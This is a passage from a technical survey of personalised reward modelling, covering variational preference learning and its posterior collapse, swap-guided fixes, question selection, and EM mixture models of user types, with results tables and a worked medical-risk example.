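The new scores can change a decision under risk if the model scores outcomes and the assistant maximises their average. Suppose a patient's scores are 4 for full health, 2.9 for moderate relief and 0 for lasting harm. An operation that cures seven in ten patients and harms the rest averages 2.8, slightly less than the 2.9 for a drug that reliably gives moderate relief. After the conversion, the three outcomes score about 0.87, 0.60 and 0.04, so the operation averages 0.62 and now scores higher than the drug. A model that scores whole options, with their odds included, avoids this problem because the conversion keeps each user's options in the same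 order.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Like PReF, VPL can select the questions for new users. Poddar and colleagues look for the set of pairs whose answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. They draw many candidate sets from the data and run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set. The number of patterns grows from four for two pairs to 256 for eight. The search happens once, after training, and every new user then gets the same questions.

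Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl in one of five places in a house. Most of the simulated users liked the desk best, and the pooled model learned to favour the desk for everybody, including the minority who preferred another place. VPL recovered each user's own ranking. The researchers also compared selected questions with random ones, and robots reached the same performance with half as many selected questions. They also report that about two selected questions could match about eight random ones.

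However, the questions that reveal most about z may not reveal most about risk. If users differ mainly in their preferences about length, as in the earlier example, the most informative questions about z will concern length. It would be better to choose the questions that reveal most about the decision the assistant has to predict.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) takes that approach with an encoder based on VPL. It uses the person's earlier answers to pick the question that should most help predict a set of target answers, and it stops when no remaining question would add much. In a test on 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a full set of answers would have brought.

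The personal information helped much less on a second survey, which included opinions on medicine, science and risk. When Xu and colleagues used people's general beliefs about the world to predict their other answers, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.2%. Having an opinion about risk is also different from choosing to take a risk.

### Pets and UltraFeedback-P

For language models, Poddar and colleagues built two datasets of their own because they knew of no large collection of choices by people with truly different preferences.

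Pets contains sentences GPT-4 wrote about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. It has two types of simulated user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairs of animals. The context consists of one to four of the user's choices between dogs and cats, so one choice is enough to identify the type.

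UltraFeedback-P is harder. It starts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each simulated user always chooses the answer with the higher score on one of these attributes. The two-type version has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and the encoder received eight of the user's choices, drawn from a fixed pool that works like a short questionnaire. The four-type version has one user for each attribute, and the encoder received between two and eight choices.

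The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. Distributional preference learning, like the pooled model, has no input for the user.

| Dataset | Language model | Pooled model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | GPT-2 | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
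| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |

On Pets, the pooled model looks excellent overall, yet it does little better than guessing on the only pair where the users differ.

Poddar and colleagues' choice of data largely determined the pooled model's result on UltraFeedback-P. In the two-type version, they removed every pair on which the users agreed or had no preference. Any single ranking of a remaining pair is right for one type and wrong for the other, so a pooled model can't do better than 50% overall. The gain of 25 percentage points is real and comes from the kind of pair that matters most for someone with an unusual preference. But only about one pair in sixteen remained after filtering, so the gain over the whole collection would be far smaller. The filtering also made the encoder's task easier,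 since every pair in the context distinguished the two types.

The four-type version is closer to ordinary data because it excluded only pairs on which all four types agreed, so some pairs in the context didn't distinguish between two of the types. VPL gained only eight points over the pooled model. In another experiment, Poddar and colleagues trained on the honesty user alone, and the pooled model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. If the other three types are about as predictable, a model given each user's type would score around 77%, and VPL closed roughly a third of the gap between the pooled model and that score.

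These results also provide little evidence about the penalty term. Poddar and colleagues list its weight, β, as 0.0001 for Pets and zero for UltraFeedback-P. In the UltraFeedback-P runs, nothing kept the users' values of z close to the prior, so a value drawn from the prior for a new user might not resemble any value the decoder was trained on.

After training, they also flipped some of the answers in the context to simulate user mistakes. VPL still beat the other models with 25% of the answers flipped, and longer contexts made it more robust. That is plausible, because when every question separates two equally common types, eight answers with a quarter of them flipped still point to the right type about 93% of the time. At 50%, the answers carry no information, and VPL did only as well as the pooled model. But these flips were random, and if a patient kept misreading the odds in the same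 way, a longer context would only make the model more confident in the wrong z.

The simulated users in this data differ over animals or the qualities of a text, and none of them chooses between options with different odds. VPL could in principle represent one of the fifteen patients, but it would need the same kind of training data as a learned feature for risk, and a context that includes some choices between options with different odds.

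Later tests of VPL on other data have had mixed results. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found it the strongest of several personalised reward models on XRec, a dataset in which the same users appear repeatedly. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested it with real chatbot users and measured accuracies of only 55% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Kim and Kim ran VPL on their own versions of UltraFeedback-P and found that it barely differed from the pooled model.

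## When the model ignores the user variable

Kim and Kim attribute VPL's poor result to posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for z (the posterior) becomes the same for every user and the scoring network's output does not depend on z. A patient's answers to eight questions about earlier treatments would then have no effect on the model's predictions. Each of the hundred patients would get a 15% chance of choosing the operation, just as in the pooled model. This is hard to detect from the training loss, which still falls as the network learns what most people prefer.

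### How the variable becomes empty

The encoder and the scoring network start training together, and each needs the other to be useful. At first, the encoder's output, z, is little better than random noise, while the texts of the two options already contain useful information. The scoring network therefore learns mainly from the texts and may reduce its use of z because the noise makes its predictions worse.

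The encoder learns to fit people's choices only through the scoring network. If changing z no longer changes any score, the fit term gives the encoder no gradient, and only the divergence penalty still affects it. That penalty is lowest when every user's z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In VPL, Kim and Kim observed that the encoder's output carried some information early in training and then drifted towards those values.

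They suggest that the model ignores z because long texts and ambiguous choices are hard to compress into it, which makes its early values unstable, and because the scoring network can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone. *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (2022) lists other causes from earlier research, such as an encoder that adapts too slowly compared with the rest of the model. It also points out that individual components of z can collapse while others remain useful, so a model could keep a component for answer length and lose the one for risk.

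A short calculation shows why rare disagreements are vulnerable. Suppose users disagree on a share f of all pairs, and let D be the average divergence between their z and the prior. On a disagreement pair, z can't improve the average fit by more than the information it carries about the user, which can't exceed D. On the other pairs it brings no improvement. After subtracting the penalty, z can therefore add at most

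$$fD - \beta D = (f-\beta)D$$

to the training objective. If β is larger than f, the best z is an empty one. For a taste for risk that matters in 2% of pairs, this happens at any β above 0.02.

That can't be the whole explanation for Kim and Kim's results on UltraFeedback-P, where β ranged from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. With such a light penalty, using z would lower the total loss even if disagreements were very rare, but the model may be slow to learn to use it. Suppose a simple linear version of the model is trained by plain gradient descent, and z starts with almost no information. It then gains information at a rate proportional to f. A difference that matters in 2% of pairs would emerge fifty times more slowly than one that matters in every pair, and training might end before it does.

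### The swap test and active units

Kim and Kim tested the encoder by creating an opposite of each user, with the chosen and rejected options swapped in all of the user's pairs. They ran the encoder again and compared its output, z, for the two versions. If z is the same for both, the encoder isn't using the choices.

They ran this swap test on Pets, where the users disagree only about dogs and cats. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the swap reversed the sign of the mean of z and left its uncertainty almost unchanged, which makes sense because a reversed answer is as informative as the original. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference between the two outputs shrank to zero during training.

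One test of the scoring network replaced a user's z with random noise from the prior. Under VPL, this barely changed the probability the model gave to the user's actual choices.

They also counted active units, the components of z whose mean differs noticeably between users:

$$\text{active units} = \#\{\,j : \operatorname{Var}_{\text{users}}(\mu_j) > 0.005\,\}.$$

In their models, z has 1,024 components. The threshold for counting a component as active is low. A variance of 0.005 is a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 1 for the prior, so an active component can carry very little information. A component can also vary for the wrong reason, such as two users with the same tastes answering different questions.

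*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* recommends checking each component's divergence from the prior instead. The two checks can give different results. For example, an encoder that gave every user a mean of 3 would have a large divergence but no active units.

### VPL on the Llama models

Kim and Kim trained VPL on versions of UltraFeedback-P with two and four user types, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the percentage of active units in brackets.

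| Language model and data | Pooled model | VPL, β = 0.0000003 | VPL, β = 0.000003 | VPL, β = 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, two types | 62.25 | 62.04 (0) | 62.37 (88) | 62.29 (14) |
| 3B, four types | 57.07 | 56.91 (0) | 57.03 (0) | 57.00 (0) |
| 8B, two types | 62.59 | 62.46 (0) | 62.66 (91) | 62.54 (91) |
| 8B, four types | 57.40 | 57.25 (0) | 57.14 (0) | 57.18 (0) |

With four types, VPL had no active units at any penalty and never beat the pooled model. With two types, the share of active units ranged from 0% to 91%, but accuracy hardly changed. Evidently, an encoder can find differences between users that don't help predict their choices.

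Weakening the penalty didn't reliably prevent collapse either. With two types, the lightest penalty left no units active, while a penalty ten times heavier left about 90% of them active.

On Pets, the smaller model reached 99.7% with VPL. The larger one reached 75%, compared with 61% for the pooled model, so it must have made some use of z. This doesn't fit the complete collapse in the swap test, although the two results may come from different training runs.

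### Why the original results were better

In the original experiments, VPL beat the pooled model by at least 25 percentage points with two types of user and by eight points with four.

The data probably explain much of the difference. The original two-type dataset left out every pair on which the types agreed, which limited the pooled model to about 50%. Kim and Kim's pooled model scored 62%, which implies that their data included such pairs. The sizes of their datasets suggest the same. The four-type version has 111,272 training samples, exactly twice the 55,636 in the two-type version, so the number per type is the same in both. If Kim and Kim had removed the pairs on which all types agreed, that number would probably have differed between the versions.

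In the original two-type data, the scoring network could reduce the loss only by using z, because it could learn nothing useful from the texts alone. When the data include agreement pairs, the network can reduce the loss without z. Agreement pairs can also fill the context that the encoder reads, leaving little evidence about the user's type.

Kim and Kim suspect that powerful scoring networks make collapse more likely. The larger model's trouble with Pets fits that view, but size can't be the only cause, because the original experiments succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Kim and Kim's 3-billion-parameter model collapsed. The original experiments also used no penalty on UltraFeedback-P, whereas all three of Kim and Kim's values of β were above zero. Neither group compared UltraFeedback-P with and without the agreement pairs while keeping the model and penalty fixed, so it's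 unclear how much each difference contributed.

### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes three changes to VPL. One is an extra loss that rewards the encoder for responding to swapped choices as the successful model did on Pets:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

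Here μ is the mean of z, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and η is the weight on the variance term. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when swapping a user's choices reverses the direction of the mean and leaves the direction of the log-variance unchanged. Since the cosine ignores length, the loss can be zero even when the mean vectors are very short.

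SPL also replaces the encoder's normal distribution with a more flexible one. A normal distribution has a single peak, which may be a poor description of a user who could belong to either of two quite different types. SPL passes z through two further steps, called a flow, each of which shifts and rescales it:

$$z_k = \text{shift}(z_{k-1}, c_d) + \text{scale}(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication. The vectors c_d and c_s come from an extra encoder output, c. The vector c_d is half the difference between c and its swapped version, so it changes sign under swapping. The vector c_s is half their sum, so it doesn't change. For example, if c is (3, 1) and its swapped version is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Information about the direction of a user's preferences can then shift z, while information that doesn't depend on the direction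 can only rescale it.

The remaining change, adaptive conditioning, makes the scoring network turn z into a multiplier and an offset for each number in an option's description. The network can then give a feature more weight for one user and less, or even negative, weight for another.

With four types, SPL reached 61.56% on the 3B model and 62.21% on the 8B model, between four and five percentage points above the pooled model. On the 3B model, 82% of its units were active, and on the 8B model, 96% were. With two types, the gain over the pooled model was only about one point. SPL took about 2% more GPU time than VPL on the 3B model. SPL's 61.56% isn't comparable with VPL's original 61.49%, because the pooled models scored 57% on one dataset and 53% on the other.

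The flow seems to matter most. With four types and the 8B model, Kim and Kim found:

| Parts of SPL in use | Accuracy (%) | Active units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance loss | 57.18 | 0 |
| Flow | 59.10 | 11 |
| Guidance loss and flow | 62.14 | 94 |
| Flow and adaptive conditioning | 62.08 | 93 |
| All three | 62.21 | 96 |

On this model, the flow worked well only when at least one of the other two parts was present. Removing the guidance loss had a larger effect on the 3B model, lowering accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%.

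Adaptive conditioning helped when the choices contained errors. After Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels, SPL on the 3B model reached 61.41% with adaptive conditioning and 58.08% without it.

Like VPL, SPL needs enough evidence from each user. When SPL had only two to four of a user's choices, rather than the usual up to eight, its accuracy was 58.12%, about one point above the pooled model's 56.94%. VPL scored 56.92% in the same test, even though 31% of its units were active.

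### A risk-taker's mirror image

Kim and Kim did not test SPL on choices about risk. The analysis below is about whether its guidance loss would help with someone who agrees with the majority on almost everything except one kind of risk.

A cautious patient choosing among three treatments, one safer, one riskier and one useless, ranks them in that order. A bold patient prefers the riskier treatment but still ranks the useless one last. This differs from reversing all of the cautious patient's choices, which would put the useless treatment first and the safer one last. Hardly anyone has preferences like the reverse of either patient's.

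Suppose the encoder reads eight earlier choices from each patient. Seven are between a good hospital and a worse one, and everybody picks the good one. The eighth is between a safer and a riskier treatment. Write +1 for a choice that matches the majority and −1 for one that doesn't, and compare two simple encoders:

| Encoder | Cautious patient | Bold patient | Cautious patient, reversed | Bold patient, reversed |
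|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the seven hospital choices | 7 | 7 | −7 | −7 |
| Reads only the treatment choice | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both encoders' outputs mirror perfectly when the choices are swapped, so both encoders pass the swap test and minimise the mean part of the guidance loss. But only the encoder that reads the treatment choice can distinguish the two patients. The guidance loss doesn't favour that encoder, so only the fit term can steer training towards it. Based on the calculation above, the signal from the fit term appears to be weak when few pairs involve risk.

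The swap test can therefore miss a real problem. Counting active units would reveal the problem with the encoder that adds up hospital choices, because that encoder gives every real patient the same value.

The assumption of mirrored users suits Pets very well because the context contains only choices between dogs and cats, so reversing a dog-lover's choices gives exactly those of a cat-lover. The method can also help when real users aren't opposites. SPL improved predictions with four user types on Kim and Kim's version of UltraFeedback-P, which seems to include many pairs on which the types agree. Unrealistic opposites also do little direct harm, because SPL trains the scoring network only on the z of real users.

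A developer who knew which pairs involved risk could reverse only those. In the example, this would turn the cautious patient into the bold one, a person who could exist. The same change would also test the finished model better, because the predicted chance of choosing the operation should rise when the patient's one answer about risk changes.

### Invalid numbers in control tasks

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) also reports posterior collapse in VPL. The researchers trained VPL on simulated tasks such as driving, moving a humanoid body and operating a kitchen with a robot arm. In the humanoid and kitchen tasks, the encoder began to return "NaN" for the mean of z. NaN means "not a number" and is the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero.

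That is a different failure from an ignored user variable, where the model's numbers stay valid and its predictions look ordinary but are the same for everyone. Once z is NaN, the scores that depend on it are normally NaN too, and training breaks down. A developer would notice this quickly and would check the numerical stability of training, not whether the loss rewards the use of z. Kalra and colleagues found that giving the encoder fewer choices from each user often made training more stable. In the kitchen task, the failure occurred with 30 choices, each between two sequences of 280 steps. But training also failed in the humanoid task, with 5 choices as well as with 25.

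Their successful runs provide better evidence of an ignored variable:

| Task | Pooled model's accuracy (%) | VPL's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, three users | 70.2 | 66.7 |
| Reaching, four users | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| Humanoid, five users | 76.3 | 74.9 |
| Kitchen, two users | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| Kitchen, three users | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Kitchen, four users | 55.3 | 51.7 |

In the two-user kitchen task, one simulated user wants the robot to open the microwave and the other wants it to move the kettle. Over five runs, VPL averaged 63% for the first user and 38% for the second, with standard deviations of nearly 40 points, but its average over both users stayed close to 50% in each run. This suggests that each run learned roughly one user's ranking, determined by chance, and applied it to both. Kalra and colleagues' method finds a few main directions of disagreement and weights them for each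 user. It reached 100% when the training data also identified who made each choice, so the choices contained enough information to tell the users apart.

The driving task comes closest to a choice about risk, since one simulated user wants to drive fast and another wants to avoid collisions. But fast driving endangers other people, so the user isn't choosing a risk only for themselves. VPL did worse on this task than the pooled model.

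### The right user's variable and somebody else's

VISTA, the system that selects survey questions, combines VPL's encoder with the swap penalty and adaptive conditioning. Xu and colleagues also added free bits, a safeguard that leaves a certain amount of divergence unpenalized so that z can carry some information.

Collapse remained common while Xu and colleagues were looking for good settings. Six of 15 trial runs ended with a loss of around 0.5, which they interpret as a collapsed posterior, while the other nine ended at 0.03 to 0.05. The penalty weight, β, didn't separate the two groups, since a run at 0.214 succeeded and one at 0.031 collapsed. They chose 32 components for z because all three runs with that size succeeded, although three runs are too few to show that it reliably avoids collapse.

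VISTA also refines z for each user. After the encoder has made its estimate μ₀, the system takes 100 small optimisation steps towards

$$\mu^{*} = \arg\min_{\mu}\Big[\text{loss on the user's own answers} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mu-\mu_0\rVert^2\Big].$$

Refining a user's z can help someone with an unusual combination of views, for whom an encoder trained on the whole population may give a poor estimate. It doesn't help if the scoring network ignores z, because changing z would not reduce the loss. During training, Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between refining each user's z and training the scoring network on the refined values, which already fit each person's answers.

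The evaluation compares three versions of the same prediction to check that the result depends on the person. One uses the respondent's own z, one uses no personal information, and one uses the z of another respondent chosen at random. If the model ignored z, all three would be equally accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Own z | No personal information | Another person's z | Gain over another person's z (points) |
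|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated food preferences | 62.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 11.4 |
| World Values Survey | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 8.7 |
| World Values Survey, contested questions | 71.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 16.0 |
| Opinions on medicine, science and risk | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 2.0 |

The food result is close to the ceiling, because the simulated users choose so inconsistently that even a model given their true tastes would reach only 66%. On the World Values Survey, predictions were worse with another person's z than with no z, so the scoring network was using the variable. This comparison is more informative than counting active units because it measures whether the differences between users improve predictions.

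These gains don't show how much the swap penalty contributed. PAL, the ideal-point model, has no prior for its user weights to collapse onto, and using a person's own representation instead of someone else's improved its results by 9.3 points on food, 6.6 on the World Values Survey and 2.1 on the opinion questions. Survey answers may also suit the mirroring assumption better than medical choices do, because the reverse of a religious traditionalist's answers may resemble a real secular liberal's, while a patient whose choices were reversed would prefer the worse hospital.

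Xu and colleagues then used z to adjust a language model's answers to the survey. Where a respondent's answer differed from the most common one, using that respondent's z instead of an average z raised the model's accuracy by 6.4 points, but only to 41%. Even a model that uses z can therefore give the most common answer most of the time on these questions.

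## Mixtures of user types

A mixture model replaces the continuous user variable with a small number of types, K. Each user belongs to one type, and each type has its own scoring function. One type might rank the operation above the drug treatment and another the reverse, so the model can represent a deliberate choice of the riskier option if at least one type's function scores that option higher. The data don't include users' types, so training infers them from the choices while fitting the scoring functions.

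Write r_k for type k's scoring function and η_k for the share of users who belong to it. The probability of everything one user chose is

$$P(\text{user's choices}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(\text{chosen}_j) - r_k(\text{rejected}_j)\big).$$

The product is inside the sum because a single type has to account for all of a user's choices. The training data must therefore again link each choice to a user.

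### Fitting the types

The usual method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step keeps the scoring functions and shares fixed and calculates the probability that user u belongs to type k:

$$\gamma_{uk} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_j)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice}_j)}.$$

The maximisation step keeps these membership probabilities fixed and sets each type's share to its average membership probability over all users. It then retrains each type's scoring function on all users' choices, weighted by these probabilities. If a patient has a 41% chance of being a risk-taker, their choices get a weight of 0.41 for that type and 0.59 for the other. The two steps repeat until the results settle.

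*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses expectation-maximization (EM) to train one language model per user type. The method, EM-DPO, needs no separate reward model. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each user type. It uses a hard expectation step, which assigns each user entirely to the type whose reward model gives that user's choices the highest probability. This rule ignores how common each type is, which matters when a user has made only a few choices.

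EM can stop before it reaches the best fit. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which uses a related method, proves only that training converges to a stationary point, where the slope of its objective is zero. A pooled model can be such a point. If all K scoring functions start out identical, they all assign the same probability to any given user's choices, receive the same updates and stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from groups found by K-means, a simple clustering method, and acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the starting point.

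### One choice from each patient

With only one choice from each of the hundred patients, the starting point determines the result of the fit. Suppose a developer fits two types to the 85 choices of the drug treatment and the 15 choices of the operation, giving the types equal shares at the start.

| Starting chances of choosing the operation | First fitted type | Second fitted type |
|---|---|---|
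| 60% and 40% | 43% of patients, who choose the operation 21% of the time | 57% of patients, who choose it 11% of the time |
| 99% and 1% | 16% of patients, who choose the operation 95% of the time | 84% of patients, who choose it 0.2% of the time |

EM stops after one round in both cases. Both results predict 15 operations per hundred patients and fit the data as well as a single type that chooses the operation 15% of the time. The hard version is more misleading because it puts everyone who chose the operation in one group and everyone else in the other, which produces two perfectly firm types. It would do so even if all hundred patients had the same tastes and chose the operation by mistake 15% of the time.

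*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal only the overall split. The paper also considers people who have no preference but must choose. If 70 of 100 patients firmly prefer the drug and the other 30 toss a coin, the average result is again 85 choices of the drug and 15 of the operation. Personalisation would help patients who firmly prefer surgery, but not those who made a random mistake or tossed a coin.

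### Repeated questions and a third option

Asking every patient twice distinguishes a population with firm preferences from one in which everyone has the same chance of choosing each option. If 15 patients firmly want the operation and 85 firmly want the drug, nobody changes their answer. If all 100 instead have a 15% chance of choosing the operation, independently each time, about 25.5% give two different answers.

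Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Code a choice of the operation as +1 and a choice of the drug as −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average answers. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two randomly chosen patients disagree 25.5% of the time in both populations. The difference is therefore 25.5 percentage points for the firm population and zero for the uniform one. A repeated misreading would also raise τ.

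Two answers per patient aren't enough to identify the coin-tossers either. In that population, 15% of patients give two different answers. The same percentage would do so if about 8% preferred the operation, 92% preferred the drug, and everyone picked their preferred treatment about 92% of the time. Letting patients answer that they have no preference would distinguish the two populations.

In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used these quantities to decide whether to personalise, ask more questions or treat disagreement as noise. The decisions were reliable only when the data included both repeated answers and answers that allowed "no preference". The simulations used 512 single answers per question, and at most 64 repeated answers and 64 that allowed "no preference". But the theoretical guarantee would require over 9,000 repeated pairs per question in this example.

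Offering a third option can also help. To show the problem with two options, Chidambaram and colleagues imagine that half of all users have one set of weights on an option's features and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Users then split 50–50 on every pair, however strong their preferences are.

Suppose people choose between a safer, an intermediate and a riskier option, with spreads of 0, 1 and 2. If nobody cares about spread, a third of them choose the intermediate option. If half have a weight of +1 on spread and half have −1, about 24% choose it. With weights of +5 and −5, fewer than 1% do. We can therefore infer how strongly people disagree from the intermediate option's share, even though each person answers only once.

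Chidambaram and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from econometrics. If scores are weighted sums of known features and those features vary enough between questions, the whole distribution of weights can be determined from an unlimited number of users who each make one choice among three options. The weights must also be independent of the options people see, and their distribution must satisfy a technical condition.

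*Learning Mixtures of Plackett–Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) gives an older result for full rankings of a fixed set of options without known features. Plackett–Luce models extend the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings, and the paper proves that a mixture of K types is not identifiable with 2K − 1 options or fewer. With two types, three options are therefore too few, but four are enough. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use works with three because the features change from question to question.

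These results are about learning which types exist and how common they are. A developer who knows both exactly may still be unsure which type a particular patient belongs to.

### From a few choices to a type

Suppose 15% of users are risk-takers, who choose the riskier option 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. The odds that a new user is a risk-taker are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Each riskier choice the user makes multiplies these odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The predicted chance of another riskier choice is 0.8γ + 0.2(1 − γ), where γ is the probability that the user is a risk-taker.

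| Riskier choices so far | Probability of being a risk-taker | Predicted chance that the next choice is riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Before a new user makes any choices, the model gives them the population's ranking. After one riskier choice, it still predicts the safer option. This prediction is reasonable because 59% of the people who make one such choice are cautious users who departed from their usual preference, but it gives risk-takers the wrong ranking.

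A safer choice divides the odds that the user is a risk-taker by four, which cancels the effect of one riskier choice. The prediction changes only when riskier choices outnumber safer ones by at least two. A risk-taker has a 64% chance of having that lead after two choices and an 82% chance after four. If only 2% of users were risk-takers, the lead would have to be at least three.

The hard assignment rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* would put this user among the risk-takers after a single riskier choice, because 80% is more than 20%. It would identify real risk-takers sooner, but most of the users it assigned to that group after one choice would be cautious.

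### Tests with simulated groups

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate users with different tastes in chatbot answers. When one group was six times as large as the other, a pooled reward model predicted 72.4% of the majority's choices and 45.2% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a mixture on 60 users, 30 from each of two groups. By the fourth round, EM had put every user in the right group. This shows that EM can separate clear types of equal size, but they didn't test it on the unequal groups where the pooled model had failed.

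Chidambaram and colleagues tested groups of unequal size and opposite preferences. Each simulated user had one of three personalities and made a single choice among phrases describing a person. The first two personalities were exact opposites, and each accounted for 30% of users. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
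| Known types | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three options per choice | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two options per choice | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Pooled training | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

With two options, the mixture was barely better than pooled training for the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. A third option helped, but most of the gap to the results with known types remained. The scores also overstate the mixtures' performance, because the researchers picked the best of the trained models for each group, while a working assistant would have to identify the user's type itself.

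In another test, each of 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for pooled training. Even training with known countries reached 74.0%, so this dataset left little room for a mixture to improve average accuracy.

### Routing by request

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, attach types to requests. A small network called a router reads the request x and sets the weight of each scoring function:

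$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big).$$

Because the weights depend on the prompt, one function can handle jokes and another can handle science questions. But two patients who type the same question about treatments get the same weights, whatever they chose before. If the weights are 0.15 for risk-takers and 0.85 for everyone else, the model from the previous example predicts a 29% chance that each patient will choose the riskier treatment.

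A second stage of training adds context to the request, such as an instruction from the user. For each labelled example, it calculates new target weights:

$$w_k \propto f_k\,P_k(\text{choice})^{1/\tau}.$$

Here τ is a temperature that controls how far one choice can move the weights. At τ = 1, this is the expectation step for a single choice, so one choice of the riskier option raises the weight on the risk-taking function from 0.15 to 0.41. The router then learns to produce these weights for similar text. It stores no membership probability for the user, so it cannot serve the fifteen patients who want surgery unless the accompanying text distinguishes them from the others.

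Shen and colleagues tested this on RPR, a dataset whose contexts state what the user cares about, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 labelled examples per criterion, MiCRo reached 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. When the scoring functions came from other datasets, MiCRo beat a single model by only one to four points. The researchers note that real users often do not state their intentions.

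### Other users as a prior

Types can also guide a continuous user variable. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, from May 2026, users' choices stay on their own devices, which leaves little data for estimating each person's z. In place of VPL's standard normal prior, the method, FedVPA-GP, uses a mixture of other users' distributions:

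$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,N(z;\mu_j,s_j^2).$$

Each user has their own weights w, which come from a Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to picking one item at random. In principle, the model could then learn about a bold patient with few recorded choices mainly from other bold patients. Another loss pulls each z towards one of a small number of prototypes (two in the experiments), so the types are discrete even though z remains continuous.

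Each simulated user had comparisons about either helpfulness or harmlessness. For users absent from training, GPT-4o preferred FedVPA-GP's answers to a fixed baseline's 63% of the time on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness, compared with 49% and 75% for a federated version of VPL. With ten users split 80–20 in favour of helpfulness, FedVPA-GP beat a pooled method by 17 points on both measures, although the minority was only two users.

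Better types would not be enough for choices about risk, because the method's adjustment for z does not depend on what the options are. The server also assigns prototypes with balanced clustering, which aims for groups of similar size. Splitting the hundred patients into two equal groups would put at least 35 who prefer the drug in the same group as the fifteen who want surgery.

### Serving a type or protecting the worst-off

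A mixture can give each user the assistant that suits their type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to electing a committee, with a further rule that decides which member to use. Chakraborty and colleagues have a different aim. They want one assistant for everybody, so they choose the policy π that does best for the type it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}).$$

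The final term penalises moving far from the original language model.

We ignore that penalty here and give a patient a score of 1 when the assistant recommends the treatment they prefer and 0 otherwise. If the assistant doesn't know patients' types, always recommending the drug gives the highest average, 0.85, but the fifteen who prefer the other treatment score 0. The max–min policy keeps the majority from deciding everything by recommending each treatment half the time, but every patient then gets the treatment they don't prefer half the time and scores 0.5 on average. If the assistant knows each patient's type, everyone scores 1.

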